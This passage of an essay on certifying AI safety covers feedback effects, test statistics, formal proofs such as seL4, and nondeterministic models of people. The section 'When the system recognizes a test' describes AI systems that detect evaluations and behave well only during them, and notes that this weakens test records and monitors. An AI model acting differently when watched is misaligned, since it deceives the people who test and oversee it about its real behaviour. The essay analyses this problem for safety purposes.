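Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads. With n drivers on it, road A takes 10 + n/50 minutes and road B takes 20 + n/50. Yesterday 500 people took each road, so A took 20 minutes and B took 30. Today a navigation app recommends A to everyone, and they all follow it. Road A now takes 30 minutes, and B would have taken 20. The next day the app sends everyone to B, which takes 40 minutes while A is empty. On both days the app recommends what turns out to be the slower road, even though its figures for the day before are correct.

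A model that includes the drivers' response can calculate the answer, which is to send 750 drivers to A and 250 to B so that both roads take 25 minutes. Responses can therefore be modeled, but this is harder when people follow the advice only sometimes and a rival app also responds.

A small trial may not trigger the response, so developers may miss it even if they release the system gradually and measure the effects, much as modifier adaptation measures the plant at each new setting. If the app has ten users, five on each road, and sends them all to A, that road takes 20.1 minutes. The five who used to take B save almost ten minutes each, so the trial looks very successful. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations through its own use, and advise developers to assume that conditions will shift.

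People can respond to a certificate too. Suppose the sales system makes a harmful mistake in one order out of 1,000, and a clerk who reviews the orders catches 90% of the mistakes. A certificate correctly states the rate of harm as one in 10,000. The clerk hears about the certificate, reviews the orders less carefully and catches only 50%. The rate rises to one in 2,000, although the AI system has not changed. A fraudster might read the certificate's assumptions and look for one to break.

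Plants also have this problem to some extent, since operators may pay less attention once automation works well. But the debris that blocked the tank's outlet was unrelated to the certificate's assumptions.

### When the system recognizes a test

A test is useful only if the system behaves in the test as it will in use. That is usually a safe assumption for a pressure controller, but it is less safe for advanced AI. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in a review by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports increased signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. Simpler machines can also detect tests if someone programs them to. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen's software had detected emissions tests and made diesel cars run cleaner during them.

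A clean test record can be much less informative if the system recognizes when it is being tested. After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. But if the system recognizes 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only about 30 tests provide evidence about its normal behaviour, and the bound rises to about 10%. If it recognizes every test, the record provides no such evidence. The testers may not know how many tests the system recognized.

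Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing has difficulty ruling out an AI system that looks for features unique to the test environment and behaves well only there. A gatekeeper that checks every action in service avoids this problem because it doesn't have to predict what the system will do. This is a point in favour of proof. Some of the problem returns if the guarantee also depends on a monitor's success rate in tests, because the AI system may make different errors outside them.

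### Where a plant is the harder case

Software is easier to model than a plant, partly because people can state the rules of a programming language exactly. A copy of a program is also identical to the original, and it does not foul or wear out. Software updates leave a record, unlike many changes in a plant.

Simulated tests are also quick. Starting up the tower at Texas City 30,000 times would have taken thousands of years, but a program that takes one second per test can run 30,000 tests in a little over eight hours. A tester can also restore exactly the same starting state each time and discard any simulated damage afterwards.

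A formal model of software can therefore be very close to the software itself. The standard example is seL4, a small kernel, the core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as its specification requires. The proof holds whatever programs run on the kernel, including hostile ones. It assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly, and later work extended it to the compiled program on some processors. seL4 was among the components that withstood attack in DARPA's HACMS programme.

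Even this model is incomplete, because the kernel's proof did not include processor timing. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, a family of attacks that recover secrets from small differences in that timing. Hardware can therefore cause the same kind of problem as the tank's blocked outlet. The specification can also fall short, since a mail server that is proved correct will deliver a fraudulent message as specified, and what happens next depends on the person who reads it.

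### What remains provable if people may do anything

The kernel's proof does not rely on predicting what other programs will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in the same way, by listing possible behaviours without probabilities, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. They suggest this because they doubt that a model of a person can be both highly accurate and understandable, and they note that such a model would itself amount to a general AI.

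A major advantage of this approach is that the proof already covers how people respond to the AI system and to the certificate, because it assumes only that they stay within the limits. It also covers attackers and other AI systems, as long as they stay within the same limits.

Some useful properties can be proved even with very wide limits. The sales system can provably stay within a budget, write only to approved addresses, and never promise more benzene than the company has. But suppose the company has 500 tonnes in stock and customers accept one offer in five on average. A salesperson relying on that average might have offers for 2,500 tonnes outstanding. The system can have offers for only 500 tonnes outstanding, because the guarantee must hold even if every customer accepts at once. Similarly, a bank would have to keep all its deposits in cash to prove it could always meet withdrawals.

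The cost can be prohibitive. Take a driverless car that travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h), reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². It needs about 2.2 seconds to stop. A pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s in any direction covers 6.5 m in that time, so the car must slow down whenever someone is within 6.5 m of its path ahead. If the pavement is 2 m from that path, a pedestrian can get there in two-thirds of a second. After its reaction time, the car has one-sixth of a second left to brake, which limits its speed to

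6 × 1/6 = 1 m/s

or less than walking pace. The developers could prove a weaker property at normal speed, such as that the car never hits anyone who enters its path at least 2.2 seconds ahead of it. That certificate would give no protection to a child who runs out later.

Nondeterminism works badly for harm through persuasion. Dalrymple's harm limit compares a run with the AI system acting and a run without it. If a customer may choose freely in each run, the model always includes a case where the customer makes a ruinous purchase only in the first, so no sales system could pass. The modellers could instead require the customer to make the same choice in both runs, but then nothing the AI system writes could influence anyone in the model. To avoid both results, they need to describe how people respond to messages, which brings back the difficulty of predicting people.

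A compromise is for the model to include an upper limit on how often people behave in certain ways, rather than an exact probability. Ammann wants ARIA's modelling languages to handle Knightian uncertainty, in which the probabilities themselves are unknown, alongside ordinary probabilities. A model might include the assumption that at most one in 100,000 pedestrians steps out too late for the car to stop. A car that passes 1,000 pedestrians a day would then have at most a 1% chance per day of meeting such a person, and it could drive at normal speed. But that limit has to come from watching pedestrians, who may take more risks once they learn that driverless cars brake for them.
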